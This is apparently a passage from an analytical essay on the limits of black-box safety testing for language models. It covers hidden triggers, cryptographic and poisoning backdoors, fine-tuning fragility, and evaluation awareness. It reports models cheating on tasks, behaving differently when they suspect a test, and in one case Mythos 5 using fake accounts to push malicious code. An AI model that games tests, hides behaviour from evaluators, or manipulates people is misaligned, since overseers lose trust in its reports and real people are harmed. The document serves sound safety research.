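Most of this evidence comes from small open models or from commercial ones that developers have since replaced. *DeflectBench* (2026) tested four frontier models on requests for fallacious arguments about 80 claims. Changing the framing and the type of fallacy shifted a single model's refusal rate by nearly 100 percentage points. But a new framing can also change what a request means, so this result is weaker evidence about the effect of wording alone.

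### When the mix of messages changes

A bound on the failure rate can remain useful after the mix of messages changes if no kind of message becomes much more common. If every message is at most W times as likely in use as in the test, the failure rate in use is at most W times the failure rate on the test distribution. Chatterji and colleagues found that ChatGPT usage shifted towards non-work messages. If the mix within work and non-work messages stayed the same, W for that shift is a little over 1.3, and a bound of 0.1% becomes roughly 0.13%. For the Faroese bank, W is 5,000, so the bound becomes 500%, which is uninformative because no failure rate can exceed 100%.

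Auditors rarely know W. In a usage study, the shares of broad categories can stay the same while usage within them changes a great deal. Levy and Perl want a running system to check whether conditions are still within the certified range. If they are not, a car would switch to a minimum-risk manoeuvre. A chatbot vendor could similarly compare incoming messages with the test log and alert the auditor when a rare language becomes common.

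Testers often have no log of deliberate misuse to draw from, so they rely on public collections of harmful requests. In *Intent Laundering*, Golchin and Wetter (2026) examined two of the most widely used, AdvBench and HarmBench. Many of the requests contain phrases that make their purpose obvious, such as "without getting caught", which Golchin and Wetter argue a real attacker would avoid. The collections are also repetitive. At one threshold of similarity, only about 11% of AdvBench's 520 requests were unique, compared with nearly 94% of an equally large set of school maths problems. A tester who counts them as 520 independent trials overstates the evidence. The collections plausibly differ from real misuse, but the evidence for this is weaker because Golchin and Wetter compared them with maths problems and not with a record of actual attacks.

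### A floor on the error of random testing

*Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) states the problem of distribution shift as theorems. One example is a self-driving car whose makers tested it on data with little snow, and whose owner drives in a snowy region. Snow is the trigger in this example, as Faroese is for model A. A trigger is a feature of the input that switches on behaviour the model does not otherwise show.

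In the first theorem, a tester draws m prompts at random from the test distribution and tries to estimate the model's average loss in use, where loss is a score from 0 for a good reply to 1 for a bad one. The model is either a safe one or one that behaves identically except when the trigger is present. The trigger appears in a share ε of test prompts and a share δ of inputs in use, and it changes the average loss by L. Whatever method the tester uses, the expected error for at least one of the two models is no smaller than

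(δL/4)(1 − ε)ᵐ

The factor (1 − ε)ᵐ is the chance that none of the m prompts contains the trigger. When that happens, both models give the same replies, so the tester cannot tell them apart. The product δL is the difference between the two models' losses in use, because one model's loss is L higher on a share δ of inputs.

The 4 comes from halving twice. Any single estimate is off by at least δL/2 for one of the two models, and if both are equally likely, the tester has that model half of the time. This argument understates the tester's error. The safest estimate, midway between the two losses, is wrong by δL/2 for either model, so a sharper argument would replace Srivastava's 4 with a 2.

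For the bank, ε is 0.0001, δ is 0.5 and L is 1. With 3,000 prompts, the auditor has about a 26% chance of meeting the trigger, and the expected error is at least about 0.09 when the true loss is either 0 or 0.5. For a 95% chance, the auditor needs about 30,000 prompts, or 3/ε, which is the rule of three solved for the number of prompts.

The theorem assumes that the tester can't sample real use. If the bank lets the auditor draw just ten of its customers' messages at random, the chance that none is in Faroese is about one in a thousand. The difficulty therefore comes from testing with the wrong mix of prompts, and a tester who sees only outputs can easily overcome it once the right mix is available. (Srivastava's more favourable bound for white-box testers assumes that they can sample real use as well as see the weights, so it doesn't show how much seeing the weights helps on its own.) But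 before a release there is no real use to sample, so the theorem's assumption is quite realistic.

### Testers who choose their prompts

A good tester would use earlier replies to choose each new prompt rather than keep drawing at random. After an odd reply in Danish, they might try Norwegian, then Icelandic, then Faroese. Srivastava's second theorem covers such adaptive testers, who may send any prompt.

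To defeat them, Srivastava scatters the triggers. A random function assigns every possible input a number between 0 and 1, and an input is a trigger if its number is below ε. The numbers for any m different inputs are independent, so earlier replies give no hint about where to look next. However cleverly the tester chooses, each new prompt has a chance ε of hitting a trigger, and m prompts together have a chance of at most mε. In the worst case, the expected error is at least

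(εL/4)(1 − mε)

With the same ε, L and m as before, this is 0.0000175, more than 5,000 times smaller than the floor for random testing, because it does not depend on δ. Scattered triggers make up, on average, the same share ε of any mix of inputs chosen without knowledge of the triggers, including the mix in use. Rare triggers therefore do little harm, and an auditor who reports a loss of zero is off by only about 0.0001.

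For L = 1, the formula reaches its maximum of 1/(16m) when ε is 1/(2m). With m = 3,000 prompts, the maximum is about 0.00002. The auditor's certificate already allows for a failure rate of 0.001, so the theorem is no reason to weaken it.

To get a large gap against adaptive testers, Srivastava uses a trapdoor function from cryptography, which is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse without a secret. Each input now has two parts, x and π, and is a trigger if applying the function to π gives x. A random pair is almost never a trigger. But someone who holds the secret can calculate a matching π for every x, so that every input in use is a trigger and δ is 1. A tester without the secret can tell the unsafe model from a safe one only negligibly better than by guessing.

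Cryptographers widely assume that trapdoor functions exist, but have not proved it. The theorem also requires that the tester cannot compute the function in the easy direction. Otherwise, as Srivastava points out, the tester could pick any π and compute x to get a trigger. Since the model must contain the function to recognise triggers, a tester with access to the weights might be able to extract it.

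The result also describes sabotage rather than an oversight like the Faroese one, because someone who holds the secret has to prepare the inputs. A saboteur who only wants to fool a black-box tester would not need cryptography. The model could be made to misbehave whenever an input contains a long random password, which the tester could not feasibly guess. The trapdoor becomes useful if triggers might leak, because each x needs its own π, and an intercepted pair does not reveal the π for another input.

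### Undetectable backdoors

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues had already proved stronger results about sabotage in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022). They imagine a bank that pays an outside firm to train a model for approving loans. The bank tests the model on a random sample of applications and finds it accurate. But the firm has planted a backdoor, a hidden mechanism that lets anyone with a secret key reverse a decision by slightly altering the application, for example by changing the last digits of the amount requested. Such altered applications are so rare in normal business that random checks will not find them.

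Their first theorem applies to any model and assumes only that one-way functions (easy to compute but hard to reverse) exist, which is about the weakest assumption in modern cryptography. An input activates the backdoor only if it carries a valid digital signature, which nobody can forge without the key. A tester who can query both the original and altered models cannot feasibly find an input on which they differ. Unlike Srivastava's trapdoor result, this holds even if the tester can read the altered model's weights. The tester might notice a signature check inside the model but still couldn't produce an input that passes it.

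In a second set of theorems, Goldwasser and colleagues show that a saboteur can hide the existence of a backdoor from a tester who has the weights and the training data. The saboteur runs the normal training procedure on the normal data and tampers only with the procedure's random numbers. The theorems assume that certain mathematical problems are hard to solve, including some that underlie encryption designed to resist quantum computers. Goldwasser and colleagues present the theorems as a proof of concept for simple networks with a single hidden layer and random features. They do not extend them to networks in which all layers are trained by gradient descent, such as language models.

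If the auditor does not trust the trainer, efficient tests may be unable to support claim 3, that no input causes failure. Suppose a training method produces classifiers that no small change to an input can fool. If a saboteur can plant an undetectable backdoor in one of these classifiers, then every input to the altered classifier has a small change that fools it, and no efficient test can distinguish the altered classifier from a sound one.

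Further training by the customer may not remove a backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues show how to modify any network so that gradient steps do not change it, and the backdoor remains. A customer who tried to fine-tune such a network would presumably notice that the training had no effect.

A customer may be able to disarm a backdoor without finding it. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest adding random noise to the inputs, which works if the customer knows roughly how large the saboteur's alterations are. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) proves that a customer can sometimes weaken or remove a backdoor with black-box access alone. The paper's methods depend on mathematical properties of the correct answers, which are easier to establish for a well-defined calculation than for the safety of a chatbot's reply.

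### Ordinary models and deliberate search

Srivastava acknowledges that these worst cases do not show that typical models contain hidden triggers. The bound for random testing is still relevant to ordinary models, because it requires only a failure that is rare in the test and common in use, which can happen without anyone planning it. The cryptographic results apply only if the trainer intends to deceive. Distribution shift is therefore the main concern for an auditor who trusts the vendor to be honest but not to foresee problems.

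Even a dishonest trainer has fewer options than the theorems might suggest. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers backdoors installed by poisoning, in which an attacker adds training examples that pair triggers with bad replies. If training on those examples teaches the model to recognise the triggers, a defender with as many labelled examples can run the same training to get a model that also recognises the triggers. If no efficient procedure can learn to recognise the triggers, the attacker's training will fail too.

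Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights, using lists of 16 numbers as inputs. Under an easy rule, the trigger depended on the number at one secret position. With 10,000 trigger examples, the attacker's models distinguished triggers from other inputs with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's with 85% to 93%. Under a hard rule, the trigger depended on a sum of all 16 numbers with secret weights. Both sides' models stayed at about 50% accuracy, which is chance level, although the attacker's had memorised most of their training examples.

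This is evidence against cryptographic backdoors in models merely trained on bad data, but it is less useful to an auditor looking for an ordinary backdoor, because the defender needs examples of the trigger and the auditor of model A has none. Kaneko also tried PICCOLO, a published method that uses the model's weights to search for triggers. When the trigger was one string or a combination of two, the examples from this search were as useful as correctly labelled ones. When it was a combination of ten, most runs did not succeed within the experiment's limit of 10,000 examples. Kaneko also gave the search the exact reply that the trigger produces, which an auditor would not know.

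Black-box search works well against models that nobody has sabotaged. Golchin and Wetter removed the overtly harmful wording from public test requests while trying to keep the intent, and models that had refused nearly all of the originals complied with most of the new versions. This change is probably too large to be explained by some revised requests being less harmful than the originals.

The likely reason is that failures in ordinary models, unlike Srivastava's triggers, are not scattered at random. Heverin found that they cluster by the kind of material requested, and Angell and colleagues found that rewording a question can raise the probability of a harmful reply from negligible to substantial. A searcher can therefore use a partial success to decide where to look next. Srivastava's adaptive tester cannot, so a skilled searcher can probably find more in a real model than that theorem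 implies.

One successful attack disproves claim 3, but even 10,000 failed attacks give no bound on the chance that the next one will work, because they are not a random sample. After a failed search, the auditor can report that it found nothing, who searched, by what methods and for how long.

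## Tests that the model or its developer can recognise

Random testing and deliberate search both assume that the model responds to a test message as it would to the same message from a customer. This assumption may fail, because anything in the input that shows it is a test can also change the reply.

### A model that sorts its messages

Imagine a model A* that consists of a sorter and two other models. The sorter sends messages that look like part of a test to a well-behaved model, and all others to a model that often fails. If it sends all 3,000 of the auditor's prompts to the well-behaved model, A* gives the same clean result as that model would on its own. By Bayes' rule, a result that is equally likely from A* and from the well-behaved model alone doesn't change the odds of which one the auditor is testing, and neither would another 30,000 prompts of the same kind.

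The auditor can still say that the tested replies were acceptable, but can't use them to infer what replies customers will get. In effect, A*'s trigger is the absence of any sign of a test, a condition that never occurs in testing but nearly always occurs in use.

A less perfect sorter would miss some test prompts. Suppose it catches a share t of them and never mistakes a customer's message for a test, and that A* fails at rate q on everything it takes to be real. Customers then experience a failure rate of q, while the auditor measures

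(1 − t) × q

A clean test of 3,000 prompts puts this product below 0.1%, so the rate for customers could be as high as 0.5% if t is 80%, or 2.5% if t is 96%. If t is 100%, the test gives no bound.

A model or its developer can recognise a test only if it differs in some way from ordinary use. If the auditor sends logged messages through the vendor's ordinary service, with the ordinary system prompt, the model or developer can hardly tell them from customers' messages. It is much less safe to assume this when testers invent a scenario, for instance to test an agent, a model that carries out long tasks using tools such as a command line.

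### How often models suspect a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is probably being tested. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tested a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 for this. In 96% of cases, the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it reliably follows its intended goals (AISI, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026).

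That figure can't simply replace t in the formula, because a model can consider a possibility without concluding that it is true, and the 96% covers only tests. If the model considered the possibility just as often in real conversations, doing so wouldn't help it tell them from tests. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats a model's propensity to distinguish tests from real use separately from its ability to do so. Its scenarios cast the model as a research assistant inside an AI company, with opportunities to sabotage safety research.

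Models can also recognise a test without mentioning it. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* cites AISI results for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, which correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed its awareness in only 2.3% of interactions. Its predecessor identified evaluations 72% of the time and disclosed its awareness in 11% of interactions. A tester who counted only disclosures would have wrongly concluded that awareness was falling.

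Written reasoning may become an even poorer guide. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's findings, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, without writing down any working. The limit for models AISI had tested before was about six minutes. OpenAI also found that its agents wrote much less reasoning when it told them a monitor was watching. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues conclude that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

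Evaluation awareness has grown quickly. In a talk summarised as *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (2025), Marius Hobbhahn of the safety lab Apollo Research put it at 1–2% for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 20.6% for later experimental models. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost none to nearly the level of American ones within a few months.

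Anthropic measures something closer to the effect of evaluation awareness on behaviour. An investigator with tools for reading the model's activations reviews each transcript from an automated audit, and a judge model scores the evidence from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the investigator could connect the awareness to a concrete choice the model made. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of transcripts from Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5.

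Anthropic acknowledges that evaluation awareness affects its confidence in its models' safety. Its *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists as a limitation that such awareness "may be more prevalent than we believe". But as cheema points out, the company says little about how much Mythos 5.2's awareness changes its behaviour, or in which direction. The 43% figure doesn't show either, because suspicion could make a model more careful in one transcript and more reckless in another.

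### Whether suspicion changes behaviour

A tester can measure the effect by varying the signs of a test while keeping the task the same. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment of this kind. Claude Fable 5.2, the generally available version of Mythos 5.2 with stronger safeguards, received a task that offered a tempting way to cheat. In some runs, the task began with the line "This environment is part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour." Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs without the line and 7% with it. The line made almost no difference for the earlier Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it.

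The work took a couple of days, and its author calls it very tentative. The line is also a much more obvious hint than most tests contain. Still, a drop of that size in one task shows that a score can depend heavily on whether the prompt indicates that it is a test. The 34% may be too low an estimate of behaviour in real use, since Fable 5.2 could have suspected a test even without the line.

Fable 5.2 rarely cheated on most of the other tasks in the same benchmark. It cheated in about 10% of runs on average, compared with about 30% for the next best model, Opus 5.5. But when peralice gave Fable 5.2 an ordinary programming task whose scoring happened to have flaws, the model exploited them. This is only one task, but it suggests that the low average reflects the model's behaviour on tasks designed to catch cheating more than its tendency to cheat in general.

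Models can also behave worse in tests than in real use. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), a study by OpenAI researchers, compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks, both in safety tests and in comparable situations in real use. All six did worse in the tests, and the gap was largest for the models that most often misstated the test's purpose.

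Hsu and Arnesen then found that telling the agent it was being evaluated made no significant difference to its success rate. Telling it the correct purpose of the test or an incorrect one shifted the rate substantially, in opposite directions. This may explain why one line had such a large effect on Fable 5.2, since that line revealed both that the test was a benchmark and that it measured behaviour.

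Other experiments suggest that models behave better when they suspect a test. Hobbhahn reports that removing evaluation awareness increased covert harmful behaviour and that adding it reduced such behaviour. When Anthropic suppressed the internal signs of test awareness in Claude Mythos Preview, the model's behaviour got slightly worse. (The section "What evidence beyond outputs adds" covers such methods.) A training method meant to stop models from scheming reduced their covert actions in 2025, but part of the improvement reflected evaluation awareness, according to the research digest *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2025).

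A model can also mistake a real situation for a test. During an AISI test of hacking ability in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to pressure a real software developer to approve malicious code. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues simulated the situation and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated.

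Mythos 5 frequently attacked even in situations where it told the researchers, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. So we can't excuse all its bad behaviour in tests by saying it thought nothing was at stake. Järviniemi and colleagues advise testers to count bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. I think they are right, because a model that misjudges what is at stake in a test can make the same mistake in use.

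Good behaviour is harder to interpret. Newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 in this investigation, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about why. The cause could be improved training, or the newer models may have recognised that they were being tested. Either would produce the same clean replies, just as the well-behaved model and A* give the same replies.

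### When the prompts become known

A test set can lose its value even if the model does not recognise it as a test. A program that contained only a list of published test prompts, each with an acceptable reply, would get a perfect score, but that score would be no evidence of how it handles any other prompt. A real model becomes somewhat like this program if its training data includes the prompts along with approved replies. This can happen without the developer intending it, because much training data comes from the public web, where test sets circulate.

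A model that can search the web can find a test's answers even if it never saw the test in training. BrowseComp tests how well models find obscure information online. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes how BrowseComp answers have leaked into academic papers, blog posts and discussions on the programming site GitHub, where a model taking the test can come across them in its searches. Anthropic also found cases in which Claude Opus 4.6 identified the test and decrypted the answers. BrowseComp measures ability rather than safety, but a published safety test can leak in the same ways.

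Developers can also tune a model against a known test without using its exact prompts, for example by training the model on similar requests until it refuses them all. The score then improves more than the model's behaviour on other requests does. This problem is often called Goodharting, after the economist Charles Goodhart's observation that a measure tends to stop working once people aim at it. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview discusses it alongside contamination as a risk to the company's evidence. Such tuning could explain why Golchin and Wetter's reworded requests succeeded so often, although the models may instead have learned to react to overtly harmful wording.

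Reuse does damage even if the vendor never sees a single prompt. Suppose the vendor has 20 candidates for model B, each of which fails on one message in a thousand, and the auditor tests them one after another on the same 3,000 prompts. Each candidate has about a 5% chance of a clean result. If they fail on different prompts, the chance that at least one of them passes is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

and the vendor will naturally release that one. The auditor's usual calculation would then put its failure rate below one in a thousand, as if the other candidates had never existed.

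The auditor can correct for this by counting attempts. Allowing a 0.25% risk of error for each of 20 attempts keeps the total risk at 5% and raises the bound after a clean result only from 0.1% to 0.2%. However, the correction requires that the vendor learn nothing except whether each candidate passed. As long as the answer is always "failed", the vendor could have listed its candidates in order before the first test, and the correction covers the whole list. It no longer works once the vendor has trained a candidate on the prompts that earlier candidates failed.

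### Private, fresh and real prompts

Keeping the prompts secret prevents developers from tuning a model to them, at least until the first test. But a vendor that runs the model on its own machines receives every prompt the auditor sends, so secrecy then depends on the vendor not keeping the prompts or training on them. Secrecy also prevents outside experts from checking the prompts' quality. For tests that involve web search, developers can block pages that might reveal the answers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 includes a blocklist for one such test, Humanity's Last Exam. However, a blocklist can't cover leaks that nobody has noticed.

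An auditor can avoid reusing prompts by drawing a new sample for every version and paying to have the new replies judged. This makes comparisons between versions less precise, because one sample may happen to be harder than another. If the same person or program writes all the scenarios, the new ones may also resemble the old ones closely enough for the model to recognise them.

Hsu and Arnesen report that prompts from real use are the best protection against recognition, and that OpenAI is starting to track the gap between tests and real use directly. But logs of real use contain few of the rare requests that could do the most harm, and a new product has no logs. Agents are also harder to test because they act on files, websites and other people. A tester can simulate these, which may make the test recognisable, or let the agent act on real ones, which puts outsiders at risk.

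An auditor with black-box access could also run each scenario with and without an announcement that it is a test, and publish the difference. A large difference would be a clear reason not to apply the score to real use. A small one could mean that the model behaves the same way whether or not it suspects a test, or that it recognised the test both times. Outputs alone may not show which is true. Apollo Research (2026) argues that outside evaluators need white-box access to deal with test awareness that a model doesn't put into words.

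## Models with identical outputs that react differently to the same update

Even if the auditor overcame all these difficulties and learned exactly how model A responds to every possible input, they could not establish claim 4, that the result holds for later versions. They could calculate A's failure rate on any distribution and check whether any input causes failure. But fine-tuning acts on A's weights, and many different sets of weights produce exactly the same replies. After the same training, models with these different weights can reply very differently from one another.

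Bakman and colleagues proved a theorem about models that have identical outputs but react differently to the same update. They presented it, with experiments on language models, at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning. A model with only two weights is enough to show how the argument works.

### Two weights with the same product

Let a model multiply its input x by one weight, w₁, and multiply the result by another, w₂:

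f(x) = w₂ × w₁ × x

With both weights at 1, the model returns its input unchanged. It does the same with w₁ = 10 and w₂ = 0.1, because their product is still 1. A tester who can only send inputs and read outputs cannot tell which pair of weights the model uses.

Suppose the owner now wants the model to output 0.9 for the input 1, and takes one gradient step towards that target with a step size of 0.1. The loss is the squared loss, ½(f − y)², where y is the target. Both versions output 1, so the error is 0.1. The slope of the loss for each weight is this error multiplied by the other weight, because the output changes more with one weight when the other is larger.

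| | Weights (1, 1) | Weights (10, 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Slope for w₁ | 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 | 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 |
| Slope for w₂ | 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 | 0.1 × 10 = 1 |
| New w₁ | 1 − 0.01 = 0.99 | 10 − 0.001 = 9.999 |
| New w₂ | 1 − 0.01 = 0.99 | 0.1 − 0.1 = 0 |
| New output for x = 1 | 0.9801 | 0 |

The version with equal weights moves slightly towards the target. In the other version, the small weight has a steep slope, so a single step takes it from 0.1 to 0, and the model then returns 0 for every input.

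This matters even to an auditor who only wants to state a failure rate. Suppose an output is acceptable if it is within 10% of the input. Before the step, neither version fails on any input, so an auditor could correctly certify a failure rate of zero for both. After the step, the equal-weight version is off by about 2% and still never fails, but the other version fails on every input except zero, so its certified rate is wrong.

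Any pair of weights (c, 1/c) gives the same function, and one step changes its output for the input 1 to

1 − 0.01 × (c² + 1/c²) + 0.0001

The result is about −3 for c = 20 and about −99 for c = 100. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (Kim, 2026) proves a version of this formula for matrices and applies it to transformers, the networks behind today's language models. A transformer uses the product of two blocks of weights, the query and key projections, to compute how strongly each word draws on other words. Doubling one block and halving the other doesn't change the product, so every output stays the same.

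Kim rescaled such pairs in trained text classifiers and confirmed that no classification changed. But to a first approximation, a gradient step would change the product 10 to 23 times as much after the rescaling as before, depending on the classifier and the layer.

Kim also tried pruning, which saves memory by removing the parts of a network that look least important, judged here by the size of their gradients. In the most extreme of 14 comparisons, two versions of a film-review classifier made identical predictions before pruning. Afterwards, one version was still 94.84% accurate, while the other had dropped to 50.92%, which is close to guessing. The two lists of 22 parts to remove differed in only four places.

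### The theorem

Bakman and colleagues call a model statically aligned if it produces none of the unwanted input-output pairs in O, and robust if this is still true after one gradient step on the dataset V, for any step size α.

In their first theorem, they prove that static alignment does not imply robustness and that no black-box test can certify robustness, even with unlimited queries. Under some technical conditions, both results hold for any non-empty O and V. For example, V can be a handful of school maths problems and O a list of requests for bomb-making instructions.

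The second part follows if there are two models that give the same reply to every input but only one of them is robust. Any black-box procedure relies only on replies, so it must give the same result for both models. It will therefore either certify the model that isn't robust or fail to certify the one that is.

The work is in showing that such pairs exist. The proof runs as follows:

1. Start with a robust network. The theorem assumes that there is one. A standard result, the universal approximation theorem, guarantees that a simple layered network can imitate it as closely as desired.
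2. Write the last layer of the imitation as a product of two matrices, W₂W₁, with h hidden units between them.
3. Choose any invertible matrix A, and replace W₁ with A⁻¹W₁ and W₂ with W₂A. The two new factors cancel, so the outputs stay the same.
4. Calculate what one gradient step on V does to the output for a forbidden input x₀.
5. Choose A so that this output becomes the forbidden one.

Step 4 gives a longer relative of the two-weight formula. Let x stand for the numbers that reach the last layer, let x̄ be the sum of the update examples, each multiplied by the model's error on it, and let S = AAᵀ. Then

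f₊(x₀) = f(x₀) − α(x̄ᵀx₀)W₂SW₂ᵀ − αx̄ᵀW₁ᵀS⁻¹W₁x₀ + α²k

where k does not depend on A. One term contains S and the other its inverse, just as c² and 1/c² both appear in the two-weight case. In the two-weight model, both terms push the output the same way, so no choice of c leaves it above 0.9801. With two or more hidden units, A can stretch some directions and shrink others, and the term with S⁻¹ can then take either sign and grow as large as necessary.

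The technical conditions exclude a few special cases. If the model already makes no error on V, for example, the gradient is zero and the step changes nothing.

A patient or lucky tester might find one of the rare triggers discussed earlier, but could not find this problem by trying more inputs, because the model does not misbehave on any input until somebody trains it further.

### How far the proof reaches

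The theorem is narrower than it might sound. The proof uses the squared loss, updates only the last two layers, and assumes the model outputs a single number, though Bakman and colleagues say the construction extends to many other loss functions. The construction also tailors A to one update, so anyone using it would have to know V and the step size in advance. Every update has some model with identical outputs that fails after it, but the same model need not fail after every update. An auditor still can't tell from the replies which of these models the vendor has.

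A stricter objection is that step 1 replaces the original network with an imitation that has a different structure and matches it only approximately. Kim's rescalings avoid this problem because they apply to the transformer itself and preserve its outputs exactly, apart from rounding. However, Kim doesn't show that these rescalings can steer a language model to a chosen forbidden reply.

The result also depends on the type of network. Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025), in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, survey what a network's function reveals about its weights. For simple networks with the tanh activation function, the function determines the weights under certain conditions, except for the order of the hidden units and the signs of some weights. Reordering the units or flipping those signs does not change how the network responds to a gradient step, so a tester who knew the whole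 function of such a network could, in principle, work out what any update would do to it. A transformer's function does not determine its weights this closely, because in the standard design each attention head (one of the units that relate words to each other) has two places where an invertible matrix and its inverse can be inserted without changing any output.

Developers mostly train language models with Adam and its variants rather than plain gradient steps. Adam adjusts the step for each weight, and its first step moves every weight by about the step size, whatever the slope. In the two-weight example, a first step of 0.1 would give outputs of 0.81 and 0, so the two versions would still differ. Kim found that updates with AdamW, a common variant, also depended on how the weights were scaled.

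Bakman and colleagues defend the requirement that a model stay aligned at every step size by arguing that a large step may make a model less useful but shouldn't teach it behaviour it previously avoided. In the two-weight example, though, the equal-weight version also reaches an output of 0 at a step size of 10, and each pair (c, 1/c) reaches it at a step size of 10/c². If an output of 0 is forbidden, none of these models is robust. A critic could fairly reply that being unable to certify this kind of robustness matters little if no model can achieve it.

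The proof fixes one step size before choosing A, so it also holds under a more lenient definition. If the definition covers only steps of size 0.1, the equal-weight version passes and its counterpart fails, but black-box testing still can't tell them apart. The result for the lenient definition is arguably more useful, because some models do meet that definition.

### How much a model can hide

The second theorem is about the amount of hidden misbehaviour, which Bakman and colleagues define as the number of pairs in O that the model produces. This number is zero before the update, and they prove that a single step can raise it to any number up to h − 1, where h is again the number of hidden units.

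Each forbidden pair sets one condition on A, which the proof turns into a linear equation. The equations have h + 1 unknowns, so if there are fewer pairs than hidden units, it is possible to solve them all and still find a valid A. Each additional hidden unit allows about one more forbidden pair, and the amount of misbehaviour that can be hidden in a network grows linearly with its spare parameters.

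For a layer with 4,096 hidden units, the limit in the theorem would be 4,095 pairs, far fewer than the number of ways to ask for a dangerous recipe. The hidden misbehaviour can become arbitrarily large, as Bakman and colleagues write, only if the network is arbitrarily wide. However, the limit applies to pairs that somebody chose one by one, and a trained language model can extend a behaviour to requests that nobody listed.

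To test the prediction of linear growth, the researchers used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a low-compute form of fine-tuning. LoRA leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small addition made of two thin matrices. The rank is the dimension that the matrices share, and the number of trainable weights is proportional to it. The researchers tried ranks of 2, 4, 8 and 16 on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta.

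Each item the model had to hide consisted of 16 random tokens (words or pieces of words) as the input and 10 random tokens as the secret output. Real text would have confounded the comparison because some passages are easier to memorise than others. An item counted as hidden if the model gave the secret output a probability of at most 10% before one harmless gradient step and at least 90% after it. The maximum number of items the model could hide grew roughly linearly with the rank.

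This agrees with the theorem, but the test is narrow. The researchers varied the size of the addition, not the size of the model, so the experiment only indirectly supports their claim that larger models can hide more. They tested only four ranks, and the count depends on how well the training worked as well as on what the model could hold in principle.

### Language models that fail after one harmless step

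For their main experiments, Bakman and colleagues deliberately trained fragile versions of two small open models, Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral-7B. They then gave the fragile and the unmodified models the same update, a single gradient step with a step size of 10⁻⁴ on 32 examples from Alpaca, a public collection of everyday instructions and answers.

They measured safety, honesty and privacy before and after the step. For safety, another model judged the replies to harmful requests from AdvBench and two other collections. For honesty, they used the share of trivia questions the model answered correctly. For privacy, they asked the model about invented authors whose details it was supposed to have forgotten, and counted how often it revealed those details.

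| Model | Safe replies on AdvBench | Correct answers on TriviaQA | Private details revealed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, unmodified | 0.975 → 0.973 | 0.588 → 0.582 | 0 → 0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, fragile | 0.954 → 0.085 | 0.549 → 0.062 | 0 → 1 |
| Mistral-7B, unmodified | 0.852 → 0.809 | 0.635 → 0.672 | 0.125 → 0.150 |
| Mistral-7B, fragile | 0.948 → 0.044 | 0.614 → 0.126 | 0 → 1 |

The unmodified models, used as controls, hardly changed. The same step made the fragile models comply with nearly every request in AdvBench and about half of those in the other two collections. Results were similar with a second judge, GPT-4o-mini. On its scale from 1 (safe) to 5 (harmful), fragile Llama's average on AdvBench rose from 1.3 to 4.6.

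In the privacy experiment, fragile Llama scored almost the same on general questions about real authors and world facts before and after the step, so the step did not simply break the models. Low accuracy on trivia is weaker evidence of dishonesty, since a broken model also gets answers wrong, but the researchers also show replies that are plainly false.

Before the update, fragile Mistral gave safe replies to 94.8% of the AdvBench requests, compared with 85.2% for unmodified Mistral. A customer who chose between them based on these results would have picked the fragile model, whose safety would collapse after a single update step.

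Unlike the models in the theorem, these fragile models do not exactly match the originals. Fragile Llama was slightly less safe than the original even before the update, and Bakman and colleagues accept that a sufficiently thorough black-box test might tell the two kinds of model apart. They reply that someone who knows which test a model will face can train it to pass. Keeping the prompts private would prevent this, but fresh prompts of a similar kind would probably not have exposed the fragile models, which passed the safety tests even though the researchers had kept all of the test prompts out of the training.

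How badly a fragile model failed depended on the data in the update. A different set of Alpaca examples had nearly the same effect on fragile Llama, leaving it with a score of 0.094 on AdvBench. Dolly, another collection of general instructions, lowered the score to 0.223 but left the model almost as accurate on trivia as before. GSM8K, a set of school maths problems quite unlike Alpaca, had much less effect. Fragile Llama still scored 0.923 on AdvBench and revealed no private details.

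When the researchers prepared a fragile Llama for steps ten times larger, one training step on GSM8K maths problems raised its average harm score on AdvBench from 1.0 to 4.9. A customer therefore can't assume that training on an unrelated dataset will leave hidden behaviour inactive.

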